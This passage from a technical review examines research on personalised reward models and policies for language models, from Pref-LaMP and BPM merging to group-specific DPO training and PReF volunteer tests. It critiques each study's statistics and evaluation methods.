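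The comparison also changes both whether the reward is personal and how it was trained, because the global reward was an ordinary one. With ordinary rewards on both sides, making the reward personal added 2.2 points on titles, and the rest of the gain came from better training. As with examples in the prompt, some of those 2.2 points could come from topic, since a reward fitted to one researcher's titles may have just learned the words of that person's field. Scoring the candidates with another researcher's reward would have tested this.

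Another objection to Rezk and colleagues' study is that its reward models were small, with 135 million parameters for TLDR and 0.5 billion for the other two datasets. But larger models alone don't seem to make the methods they tested better than a global reward. Zhang and colleagues, who developed P-GenRM, compared personal rewards with a global reward on a filtered version of PRISM. With 8 billion parameters, the global reward predicted 63.3 per cent of choices, VPL 58.3 and PAL 56.7. With 70 billion, the figures were 63.4, 59.7 and 57.8. P-GenRM predicted 65.3 and 66.2 per cent, better than the global reward at both sizes, so the choice of method probably matters more than size.

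Rezk and colleagues also altered some of the methods. PReF originally scored pairs of answers, and they rebuilt it to score single answers so that it could guide decoding. They trained the alternating version of LoRe without the pretrained reward model that its designers started from. These changes may have made both methods less accurate.

For PReF, the change of data may matter more. The PReF paper used a version of PRISM in which GPT-4o-mini played 1,200 users, with exactly 50 users judging each pair of answers. PReF starts by factorising a table of users and pairs, which works well when many users have judged the same pairs. In the real PRISM data, people judged answers to their own conversations, so the table is almost empty. PReF's poor result is therefore partly due to sparse data, though data from real people are normally sparse.

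The most serious objection is that titles leave little room for personal style, because they are short and have to name the subject. Pref-LaMP's comparisons make this worse by pairing a paper's own title with another paper's title. A reader could usually pick the right one from the abstract without knowing anything about the author. The comparisons may therefore contain almost no information about taste, which would explain why a global reward reaches 85 per cent and no personal reward beats it.

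Personal rewards might make more difference in longer texts. In *Test-Time Personalization*, the probabilistic reward recovered 51 to 60 per cent of the available gain on titles, and 63 to 84 per cent on abstracts, product reviews and posts. So Pref-LaMP is good evidence that reward accuracy can be misleading, but much weaker evidence that personal rewards can't change longer answers.

### A benchmark that is meant to predict policies

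A better set of test comparisons might make reward accuracy a more reliable guide to the generated text, and *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its set does. The benchmark uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user of a question-and-answer site and each with a rubric of points that the user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to satisfy the rubric and one to miss it. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On the rubric, the answers written to satisfy it averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5, depending on the subject area, and those written to miss it averaged between 1.4 and 1.5.

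They then used six general reward models to steer a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with either best-of-16 sampling or PPO. A larger Qwen model scored the answers against the users' rubrics. The unsteered model scored an average of 0.136 across the three subject areas.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
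| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the later scores is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.14 for two older sets of comparisons. But with only six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The benchmark ranked the best reward model first but the second-best one last.

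The PPO scores are erratic as well. Ma and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, and two of the six policies scored below the unsteered model. The policy trained with Skywork 8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on questions about society and culture. So this is fairly weak evidence against Rezk and colleagues' finding.

The six reward models received no information about the user, so each produced a single policy for everybody. If Ruth and Omar asked the same question, best-of-16 would select responses for both in the same way, even if their rubrics differed. The scores show that some general policies cover more of what people want on average than others do, but they don't show a difference between users.

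Ma and colleagues also fit personal reward models, but used them only to rank answers, not to train a policy. Adding a user's profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject when the rewards used an 8-billion-parameter model, and in 5 of 15 when they used a 3-billion-parameter model.

### A policy trained with a personal reward

Zhang and colleagues trained policies with a personal reward. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and used comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with two anonymous models and pick the better answer. Their reward model, P-GenRM, took a user's earlier choices as input and evaluated new answers for that user. They trained one version with GRPO, using P-GenRM's scores as the reward, and another with DPO, using pairs built from its choices. Each version was a single policy shared by all users, with the user's earlier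 choices included in the prompt.

Three language models then rated how well the answers suited each user, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 2.95 for the untrained model to 3.32 with DPO and 3.35 with GRPO. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 3.16. The gain appeared with all three judges and was much larger than the variation over five repeats of the evaluation. Those repeats did not include training, so they don't measure how much the scores would vary between training runs.

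When P-GenRM scored answers using only the histories of eight similar users, its accuracy fell from 72.7 to 66.9 per cent on Chatbot Arena comparisons and from 65.3 to 57.7 per cent on PRISM. Substituting similar users is a fairly demanding test, so part of what the reward learned was probably specific to the individual.

Zhang and colleagues report no policy trained on a global reward, so the effect of using personal rewards is unclear. Training on almost any decent reward might raise the judges' ratings by making the answers clearer or more complete. It is also uncertain how well such judges recognise an individual's taste. In *Test-Time Personalization*, a GPT model that saw a user's history rated candidate headlines, and its ratings had a correlation of only 0.10 with the headlines' similarity to the one the user wrote. Similarity is a narrower test than overall preference, but it concerns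 the kind of detail that might distinguish two people.

*UXBench Pro* tested its evaluator by replacing the true profile with a scrambled one. P-GenRM's policy could be tested similarly by giving it Omar's history when it answers Ruth and having judges rate the answer for Ruth. If the rating stayed at 3.35, the training would have improved the assistant for both of them without making it answer them differently.

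## Policies built for simulated people and stated preferences

It is much easier to build a policy for a simulated user than for Ruth or Omar. A simulated user is often a language model with an instruction such as "choose the concise answer", so it always applies the same rule and makes as many comparisons as the developer wants. Li and colleagues simulated ten users judging Reddit summaries, who made about 2,300 comparisons each on average, roughly a hundred times as many as a typical person in PRISM. Researchers also choose the rules, often opposite ones, such as brevity for one user and length for another.

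If the policies for two simulated users who are known to disagree behaved alike, the method would be at fault. Simulated users can therefore show whether different rewards produce policies that behave differently, but not whether real people's rewards differ as much as the simulated ones.

### Many behaviours from a few rewards

Training a policy for every combination of tastes soon becomes impractical, so researchers train on a few rewards and combine the results. One way is to give the policy the weights as an input. The developer varies the weights w during training and maximises

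average of [w_1 r_1(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y)] − beta × KL(policy given w ‖ starting model)

*Conditional Language Policy* (2024) belongs to this family. If optimised perfectly, such a policy would respond to each user exactly as a separate policy trained on that user's weighted reward would.

The other way is to train one policy per reward and average their parameters:

parameters for the user = w_1 × parameters of policy 1 + … + w_K × parameters of policy K

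*Rewarded Soups* (2023) proposed this for policies trained on different rewards. Averaging parameters sounds crude, but there is a reason to expect it to work. Each ideal single-reward policy is proportional to start(y) × exp(r_k(y) / beta). Raise each of these to the power w_k and multiply them together, and the result is proportional to

start(y) × exp((w_1 r_1(y) + … + w_K r_K(y)) / beta)

which is the ideal policy for the weighted reward. Averaging parameters has the same effect if log-probabilities change in proportion to the parameters. That is roughly true of small changes to a network, but nothing guarantees it for large ones.

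In the boiler example, suppose the starting model gives the curt answer A and the long, kind answer B equally often, and beta is 1. A policy trained only on brevity would give A 95 per cent of the time, and one trained only on warmth would give it 12 per cent of the time. An ideal merge would match separate training, giving A 88 per cent of the time with Ruth's weights (0.8 and 0.2) and 38 per cent with Omar's (0.3 and 0.7).

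Beta also affects how much behaviour changes when the weights change. With beta at 1, the share of curt answers rises gradually as the weight on brevity goes from 0 to 1. With beta at 0.1, nearly all of the rise happens between weights of 0.3 and 0.5.

The theory behind Rewarded Soups is that some set of coefficients gives a suitable merge. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Missing Coefficients* that this doesn't justify using a user's reward weights as those coefficients, which is only a practical rule.

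### Opposite wishes, switched on or off

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on conflicting preferences. Each simulated user wanted answers that either a schoolchild or only a PhD student could follow, that were either concise or thorough, and either friendly or unfriendly, giving eight combinations. GPT-4 chose one answer from each pair based on a single preference at a time, and a reward model learned from its choices.

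The first approach was to train a single 7-billion-parameter policy on all eight combinations, with the three wishes written into the prompt. The second was to train six policies on one wish each, then average the parameters of the three that a given user needed.

GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers compared the resulting answers, judging by the simulated users' wishes rather than their own tastes. The merged policies won 53 per cent of decided comparisons against the single policy when GPT-4 judged, but only 44 per cent when the crowdworkers did. Both approaches modestly outperformed an untrained model that had the wishes in its prompt, winning 51 to 55 per cent of the time according to GPT-4 and 56 to 63 per cent according to the crowdworkers.

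Merging requires less training when new preferences are added. When Jang and colleagues added a sassy tone and a sarcastic one, the number of combinations doubled to sixteen. They had to retrain the single policy on all sixteen, but for merging they only had to train two new policies.

Each wish was either on or off, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone wants slightly more of something. It also compares methods without comparing different users' policies.

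### Weights inferred from a persona's choices

Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM), which Shen and colleagues introduced in September 2026, addresses both gaps. They wrote persona descriptions and had a language model choose between outputs as each persona would. They inferred from those choices how much each persona cares about each reward in a fixed list. They kept a choice only if it stayed the same after they swapped the order of the two outputs, which removes much of the inconsistency that a real person would show.

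One of their tasks is to condense the findings of a radiology report into a short impression. It has 29 rewards, which measure such things as similarity to the radiologist's own impression, clinical accuracy and compression. For each comparison, BPM puts the rewards on a common scale, takes the difference between the two outputs on each one, and divides by the largest difference. This gives a list of numbers d between −1 and 1, and

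P(first output preferred) = sigmoid((w_1 d_1 + … + w_29 d_29) / τ)

The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and τ is larger for a less consistent persona. BPM starts from a prior in which the weights are equal on average, updates it on the persona's choices, and takes the average of each weight under the resulting distribution. It uses those averages as coefficients to merge 29 small Qwen policies, each trained with GRPO on one reward.

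Shen and colleagues also used the inferred weights to train policies for two personas. One is a ward clinician, who minds omissions more than length. The other is an emergency doctor, who wants the most urgent conclusion first and as briefly as possible. For each persona, they combined the 29 rewards into one, using weights inferred from 500 comparisons, and trained a policy on it with GRPO and 1,600 prompts. They trained a third policy with equal weights. The language model that had made the personas' choices then compared the policies' impressions of 451 other reports. The table shows how often each persona's own policy won, counting only decided comparisons.

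| Persona judging | Against equal weights | Against the other persona's policy | Against the persona's own merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward clinician | 98.4% | 100% | 59.1% |
| Emergency doctor | 85.4% | 98.0% | 48.8% |

The middle column is close to a cross-reward test, but uses the persona's judgment instead of a reward. Improvements that both personas like therefore can't explain the results in that column.

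The last column suggests that merging had already achieved most of what retraining did. For the ward clinician, though, the 95 per cent interval runs from 36 to 77 per cent, which implies that only about 22 comparisons produced a clear winner. In the rest, the judge called a tie or changed its verdict when the order of the impressions was reversed.

Chance is harder to rule out than it appears from these percentages, because each policy comes from a single training run. If the two personas disagreed only about length, any accidental difference in length between two runs would make them disagree completely about which policy was better, with a 50% chance that each persona would prefer the policy trained for it.

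The merged models avoid this problem because they all combine the same 29 trained policies, so two personas' models differ only in how those policies are weighted. The study tested two pairs of personas on each of three tasks: radiology, image captions and short stories. In all six pairs, each persona preferred the model fitted to its own choices.

Length doesn't explain all of these results either. One pair was a children's librarian and the fiction editor of a literary magazine. In comparisons between stories of similar length and reading difficulty, the librarian's model won all 33 decided comparisons when the librarian judged, and 3 of 34 when the editor judged.

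In another experiment, Shen and colleagues gave simulated users explicit weights on qualities such as imagery and surprise. They moved these weights in steps from a literary editor's to a genre editor's and fitted a new model at each step. As the weights moved, the models' win rate against an equal-weight merge kept falling under the literary judge and generally rose under the genre judge. So behaviour can follow a partial change in preference, at least with 500 comparisons for each step.

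### How far merging can move a policy

Merging takes little compute, but it limits how distinctive a persona's model can be. The next table shows how often the personas preferred BPM's merged model to each of four alternatives. Every method that learns from choices had 100 comparisons per persona.

| Alternative | Radiology | Captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 91.7% | 77.1% | 64.3% |
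| Same formula without the prior | 28.4% | 44.7% | 43.4% |
| Weights that can be negative | 24.3% | 15.6% | 33.2% |
| A separate DPO policy for each persona | 37.9% | 7.9% | 36.1% |

BPM easily beats equal weights but loses to the other three, all of which allow more extreme policies. BPM's prior pulls each persona's weights towards equal weights, which makes them steadier from one sample of choices to the next but should also make different personas' models more alike. Negative weights, as in PReF, let a model avoid a quality that a persona dislikes. DPO isn't confined to mixtures of existing policies. With 500 comparisons, BPM won 58 per cent of the time against DPO on radiology and 49 per cent on stories, but still only 16 per cent on captions.

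A merged model may not be the best available policy for its own reward. On captions, Shen and colleagues used each persona's inferred weights to score the 21 single-reward policies and 21 merges. A single-reward policy always scored highest, and it outscored the persona's own BPM merge in 125 of 126 cases. This result would be inevitable if scores changed in proportion to the parameters, because a merge's score would then be a weighted average of the scores of the policies it combines and could never exceed the best of them.

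On radiology, however, choosing the top-scoring candidate served the personas badly. With 100 comparisons, its win rate against equal weights was 53.5 points lower than the BPM merge's. The inferred reward apparently only approximated what the persona wanted, and a model chosen purely for its score fit those preferences poorly.

### A learned vector for each user

Personalised DPO, the method of Li and colleagues, uses a single policy for all users and gives it a learned vector for each one. It does not need a list of rewards. In the experiment with ten simulated users, seven always chose the longer of two summaries and three always chose the shorter. The trained policy wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the other three.

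Li and colleagues had predicted this. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a user who always picks the shorter summary must score it infinitely higher than the longer one, so the best summary has no words. The training data contained no empty summaries, so the policy had extrapolated. The difference between policies is extreme, and it arises because the simulated user is more consistent than people are. Someone who picked the shorter summary 88 per cent of the time would score it only two points higher, and presumably wouldn't want an empty summary.

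A second experiment used GPT-4's choices from Personalized Soups and treated each of the six wishes as a user. The policy never received the wishes as text. GPT-4 did, and it compared the policy's answers with those of an ordinary DPO policy trained on everyone's choices.

| Opposite wishes | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Simple or expert | 96% | 87% |
| Concise or thorough | 100% | 63% |
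| Friendly or unfriendly | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary policy gave all six users the same answers. The personalised policy must have written different answers for the user who wanted friendlier answers and the user who wanted less friendly ones, because one answer can hardly be both friendlier and less friendly than the ordinary policy's. Its advantage was smallest for the user who wanted thorough answers, perhaps because the ordinary policy's answers were already thorough. Personalised DPO also beat an untrained model that had the user's wish in its prompt, 70 per cent of the time on average.

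### The same methods with real users' data

The evidence is weaker where the preferences came from real people. Li and colleagues trained on PRISM and compared personalised DPO with ordinary DPO. Both methods received the users' written profiles, so the comparison separates the effect of the learned vectors from that of the profiles. GPT-4o played each user, with the profile and some of the user's feedback in its prompt. Three versions of personalised DPO won between 62 and 66 per cent of 76 comparisons.

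However, a tie counted as a win for both sides, so 50 per cent is not the break-even point. Ten of the 20 users were also new to the policy, which had no personal vectors for them and used the shared one instead. Any gain for those users can't have come from personal vectors. A version without the written profiles scored 51 per cent on the same 20 users and 65 per cent on a random sample of 70.

Nam and colleagues tested PLUS, which writes a summary of each user, on simulated users and on real users from PRISM. With simulated users they measured only how well the reward model predicted choices. With PRISM they also evaluated generated text, but they didn't train a policy to write it. Instead, they gave GPT-4o the learned summaries of 308 users who were absent from training, and compared its answers to two prompts per user with the answers it wrote without a summary. The answers written with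 a summary won 72 per cent of the time, or 69 per cent with GPT-4.1.

A reward model judged the answers after being given the users' survey ratings of what they value in an assistant. The users never saw the answers. As with P-GenRM's policy, some of the gain may come from improvements that nearly anyone would like, and swapping summaries between users would show how much.

### Judges that read the persona

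In most of these experiments, a language model is given a description of the user and picks the answer that user would like. In BPM, the same model with the same description supplies the choices and grades the result. If that model has a bias that no real ward clinician shares, the inferred weights can reflect it, and the grading will then reward it.

Counting only decided comparisons also makes the differences look larger. Given 500 comparisons per persona, BPM's radiology models won 88 per cent of decided comparisons against the equal-weight merge. But 35 per cent of all comparisons were undecided because the judge's verdict depended on which impression came first. Counting every undecided comparison as half a win lowers the win rate to 74 per cent.

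To check their judges, Shen and colleagues repeated the same judgements and got almost identical results. When they replaced the original judge with GPT-5-mini, the personas' opposite preferences persisted, but the size of an advantage sometimes changed a good deal. For instance, BPM's win rate against DPO on radiology rose from 55 to 83 per cent.

The results were less robust to rewording the descriptions. Five of the six pairs of personas still preferred their own merged models, but the ward clinician and the emergency doctor did not. With a paraphrased description, the ward clinician's verdict depended on the order of the impressions in 73 per cent of cases, and the clinician's own model won only 34.5 per cent of the decided cases. The 98 and 100 per cent figures for the retrained policies come from this same pair. The study reports no paraphrase test for those policies, though a gap that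 wide might well survive one.

The study's only human judge was one of its authors, who chose between captions first as the editor of a children's picture book and then as a magazine editor. In each role, the author preferred the model fitted to that role's choices in at least 89 of 100 cases, without knowing which model was which. This shows that the method can work with a person's choices, but the author was following written instructions and knew the hypothesis.

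### From personas to people

Real people supply fewer comparisons than personas do. Shen and colleagues simulated users whose choices followed BPM's own formula exactly, and measured how precisely the method recovered their weights, scaled by τ. After 25 comparisons, slightly more than a typical PRISM participant made, the 90 per cent intervals were no narrower on average (0.19) than with no comparisons at all (0.17). The estimates can still be useful despite this uncertainty, since BPM beat equal weights with as few as ten comparisons from a persona. But those ten came from a judge that had already passed a consistency check on each of them.

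People's tastes are probably also less extreme than the personas'. With beta at 1, a persona who cares only about brevity would get the curt answer about the boiler 95 per cent of the time, and one who cares only about warmth would get it 12 per cent of the time. A person who puts a weight of 0.55 on brevity would get it 68 per cent of the time, and one who puts 0.45 on it, 56 per cent. With perfect training on accurate rewards, the gap would be 83 percentage points between the personas and 12 between the people.

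## Policies trained on feedback from real people and groups

A direct test would train a separate policy for each of two real people, then ask both to choose between the policies without knowing which was trained for them. The closest experiments either train on feedback from groups or compare one person's policy with a generic model's answers.

### Principles chosen by the public

An early group experiment compared the public's wishes with a company's. In 2023 the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers used the answers.

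The 1,002 participants voted on short statements about how the chatbot should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers had removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements, 275 remained. An algorithm then sorted the voters into two groups by their votes, and each statement got the score

consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

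The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, so even if everyone in one group agreed with a statement, at least 72 per cent of the other group had to agree.

Researchers trained one model on principles from the public and another on principles from Anthropic, using Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model judges answers against written principles. The two models did equally well on language and math tests and were rated equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the issue positively where the other model refused to answer.

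Changing the principles therefore seems to have changed the model's behaviour, though with only one model per list, some of the difference could be chance. The experiment provides little evidence about how differences between people affect a model's behaviour, because the consensus score filters out whatever the two groups disagree about. Training one model on each group's favourite statements would have tested this, and the necessary votes already existed.

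### Separate models for separate groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained models separately on feedback from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

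The responses came from a 7-billion-parameter model without safety filters. It answered some prompts plainly and others in a role, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. The responses therefore expressed a wide range of values, which ordinary chatbot responses often don't. At least two people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85 per cent of cases.

Some groups also differed on average. The odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18 per cent lower for men than for women. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 27 per cent higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44 per cent higher for Black participants than for White ones. The differences in probability are smaller. For example, if a woman had a 50 per cent chance of calling a response toxic, 18 per cent lower odds would give a man a 45 per cent chance.

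Ali and colleagues then trained a separate model on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They used DPO, so the reward exists only implicitly, in the trained policy. To form the pairs DPO needs, they treated the better-rated response as chosen and the worse-rated response as rejected. They repeated every comparison on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

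GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses. It rated toxicity from 0 to 1 and gave a yes-or-no verdict on emotional awareness. Averaged over the seven models, the differences were as follows:

| Groups compared | Quality trained and scored | Difference in score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | 0.046 | 0.001 |
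| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

In the first row, the judge found about five more emotionally aware responses per hundred from the models trained on liberals' ratings. The p-value implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly one to nine per hundred, so the true difference could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate.

The groups' models didn't differ detectably on the quality they weren't trained for. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings and models trained on men's had similar emotional awareness, and models trained on different groups' emotional-awareness ratings were about equally toxic.

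Some of these differences are large compared with the overall effect of training. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised that score by 0.083 over the untrained models, and the gap between liberals' and conservatives' models is more than half that gain. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between women's and men's models, so most of the effect of training on toxicity ratings was common to both sexes. These ratios are rough because the groups' models were trained on fewer ratings than the models trained on everyone's.

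All seven starting models were "uncensored" versions, which are more willing than ordinary assistants to write offensive text. Training on women's or men's ratings would change much less in an assistant that hardly ever writes toxic text, so the gap would probably be smaller.

### How generous raters can get a lower-scoring model

Conservatives and Black participants rated the original responses as more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Both can be true because DPO uses only which of two responses was rated higher. If one person rates a sympathetic response 4 and a dismissive one 2, and a more generous person rates them 5 and 3, both supply the same training pair. A group's average rating therefore doesn't determine whether its model will score higher or lower on emotional awareness.

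Generous ratings could still matter indirectly. Someone who gives both responses a 5 hasn't ranked them, so a generous group may give the model less to learn from.

A related problem is that the two responses in a training pair would usually have had different raters, because each participant rated five responses drawn at random from 1,761. If a lenient person gives the dismissive response a 4 and a strict person gives the sympathetic one a 3, the dismissive response ranks higher in the pair, even though both people might have preferred the sympathetic one. The more a group's members vary in leniency, the more such misleading pairs its data will contain.

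Models trained on different groups' emotional-awareness ratings showed no significant difference in toxicity. This is modest evidence against the explanation that the data from conservatives and Black participants was simply less informative. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by about 0.146 as a side effect, and less informative data would probably have lowered it less. However, a real difference between the groups' models could have been too small to detect.

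The groups may also have understood emotional awareness differently. Perhaps conservatives gave more credit to blunt practical advice, while the judge, GPT-4o-mini, favoured expressions of sympathy. A model that had learned exactly what conservatives wanted would then score lower for it. Ali and colleagues found 85 per cent agreement between the judge and two human experts on 50 responses, but that doesn't show whose idea of emotional awareness the judge's scores reflect.

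The low score therefore doesn't mean that the conservatives' model served conservatives badly. Testing that would require conservatives and liberals to rate both models' responses, as in a cross-reward test but with people in place of the learned rewards.

### Compared with the choice of method

Ali and colleagues also varied the technical choices while training on everybody's ratings. On toxicity, several of these choices made a larger difference than the sex of the raters:

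| What changed | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | 0.044 |
| All ratings or the majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |

The top two rows are too close to rank, given the uncertainty in each. The order is also less clear for emotional awareness, where DPO and GRPO differed by 0.055, barely more than the models for liberals and conservatives did. So we can't conclude that the training method always matters more than the people giving feedback.

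Averaging the ratings of each response lowered toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating did (0.242). Majority voting lowered it by 0.158, little better than using one rater per response (0.146). Ali and colleagues take the third row as evidence that disagreement between raters is a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority views. The result for averaging doesn't support that reading very well, because an average also erases who disagreed. Majority voting may do worse just because it loses the finer gradations in the ratings. With about three raters per response and five possible ratings, there is often no majority, and the method then breaks the tie at random.

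Keeping only the responses on which all raters agreed worked worst, with a reduction of 0.039. This discarded about 85 per cent of the responses and left the model very little to learn from.

The gap between DPO and GRPO is the largest but the hardest to interpret. GRPO needs scores for responses the model has just written, which no participant has rated. Ali and colleagues give a rule for turning a human rating into a reward but describe no reward model that would supply ratings for new responses. GRPO's tendency to favour common preferences is unlikely to explain the gap, since both methods used the same pooled ratings. The gap may be due more to this particular setup than to GRPO.

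A comparison of Ruth's policy with Omar's has to keep everything except the rater the same. If Ruth had rated on a five-point scale and Omar had only answered yes or no, the difference in rating format alone could make their policies differ as much as the women's and men's models do.

### Chance differences between groups of raters

Ali and colleagues report no repeated training runs with different seeds, and no control in which they split raters at random. The differences were consistent across the seven models, which partly makes up for the missing seeds, because chance variation in training would be unlikely to push most of the models in the same direction.

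But all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings, so any chance differences in who took part would affect all of them. The 138 Black participants gave five emotional-awareness ratings each, which limits each side of that comparison to 690 ratings, a fraction of the 3,740 that White participants supplied. Training on several different samples of 690 ratings from White participants would have shown how much two models can differ even when their raters have the same ethnicity. Without that baseline, nobody can say how much of the 0.046 is due to ethnicity.

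The five responses each participant judged were also chosen at random, so the Black and White participants in the comparison judged partly different sets. Some of the gap could come from the responses instead of the raters.

The noise floor could be fairly high. Two random halves of the women could easily have produced somewhat different models too, because people in the same group didn't agree very much. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 for both women and men.

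When agreement is low, a small gap between groups can also hide large gaps between individuals. In the boiler example, Ruth picks the curt answer 88 per cent of the time and Omar picks it 38 per cent of the time. Suppose 60 per cent of one group choose like Ruth and 40 per cent like Omar, and another group has the opposite mix. The first group would pick the curt answer 68 per cent of the time and the second 58 per cent. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and beta is 1, perfectly trained policies for the two groups would differ by 10 percentage points in how often they give the curt answer, compared with 50 points for policies trained on Ruth and Omar separately.

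Both groups lean towards the curt answer, so with beta at 0.1 their policies almost always give it and differ by less than 4 points. Ruth's and Omar's policies differ by 99 points. An experiment that compares groups could therefore find almost no difference between policies in a population where personal policies would give opposite answers.

Some of the disagreement behind the low alphas must come from carelessness or indecision rather than differences in taste. Nobody rated the same response twice, so the study can't show how much.

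### Volunteers who judged answers chosen for them

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF, their weighted-sum reward, on simulated individuals. They learned its base reward functions from 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as preferring formal and concise responses. After ten answers from a new simulated user, PReF's responses beat the starting model's 83 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for VPL and 59 per cent for PAL. After twenty answers, PReF reached 85 per cent and VPL stayed at 80 per cent.

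On their version of PRISM with simulated users, they also compared PReF with the instructions each real participant had written for a chatbot. Answers that followed those instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9 per cent of the time, while answers guided by PReF did so 80.2 per cent of the time after ten choices. The learned reward did much better than the written instructions, but the judge was again a language model.

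For the human test, Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT with a background in science or engineering. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. The researchers used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the last 15, one answer came straight from GPT-4o and the other was a personalised revision of it. The volunteers didn't know that the task had two parts.

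The researchers couldn't retrain GPT-4o, so they had it revise its answer many times, each time with randomly chosen traits such as "humorous" and "confident". They then used the volunteer's reward to select one revision, which made the personal policy a form of best-of-N.

The personalised answers won 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 57.4 to 76.6), well below the 83 to 85 per cent for simulated users, even though the base reward functions were the same. This is probably because each simulated user cared about two of the traits the researchers had used to build the data, while the volunteers may have cared about other things.

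The volunteers also differed in how much they gained. Some chose the personalised answer almost every time, and others had almost no preference. The interval is about twice as wide as it would be if the choices were independent and everyone had the same chance of preferring the personalised answer. If the interval reflects the spread across people, their underlying win rates had a standard deviation of more than 20 points. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the small set of traits offered some people nothing better than the default.

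The volunteers compared their own policy only with a generic one and never saw an answer selected for somebody else, so the 67 per cent doesn't show that personalizing the reward caused their preference. The answers from their own policies had also gone through a revision and a selection that the generic answers hadn't. If most of these scientists liked, say, a more confident tone, Omar's reward would also have selected answers that Ruth preferred to the generic ones.

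A cross-reward test would have taken little extra effort because each prompt already had a pool of revisions, and another volunteer's weights could have been used to select one.

Human judges matter here because language models tend to rate personalised text more highly than people do. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, extracted facts and preferences from real users' past conversations and had language models use these to personalise new answers. People judged the personalised answers to be no better than generic ones in 54.6 per cent of cases, whereas language-model judges widely rated them as better. The people were hired annotators, not the users themselves, so they may have missed things the users would have valued. The method also used written descriptions instead of a learned reward. But the result is a good reason to discount PReF's 80 per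 cent with simulated judges more heavily than its 67 per cent with volunteers.

The same researchers trained reward models on the annotators' ratings of personalised answers, but the rewards correlated only modestly with people's ratings, so a better automatic judge may be hard to build.

### Robots that learn one person's handshake

Behaviour is easier to measure in robotics, where a policy may come down to a few physical quantities. Chappuis, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2024), in *Learning Human-Robot Handshaking Preferences for Quadruped Robots*, taught a four-legged robot to shake hands with 25 people. The robot sat on its hind legs and raised a front foot, and when the person gripped it, the robot moved the foot up and down for three seconds. Each person compared ten pairs of handshakes, and an algorithm fitted a reward to the choices:

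reward = w_1 × amplitude + w_2 × frequency + w_3 × stiffness

Stiffness here means how strongly the robot resists being pushed off its intended path. The settings that the algorithm identified as best for each person were spread as follows:

| Setting | Range offered | Average optimum | Standard deviation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | 1 to 10 cm | 4.9 cm | 1.15 cm |
| Frequency | 1 to 3.5 Hz | 2.1 Hz | 0.39 Hz |
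| Stiffness | 30 to 200 | 91 | 21.7 |

The learned handshakes did differ, but their settings had only about half the standard deviation of settings drawn evenly from the ranges. No participant repeated the ten comparisons, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining spread comes from differences in taste and how much from the error in fitting three weights to ten choices. The formula is a weighted sum, which is highest when every setting is at one end of its range, but the reported optima cluster near the middle. Chappuis and colleagues don't explain how they got these optima from the formula.

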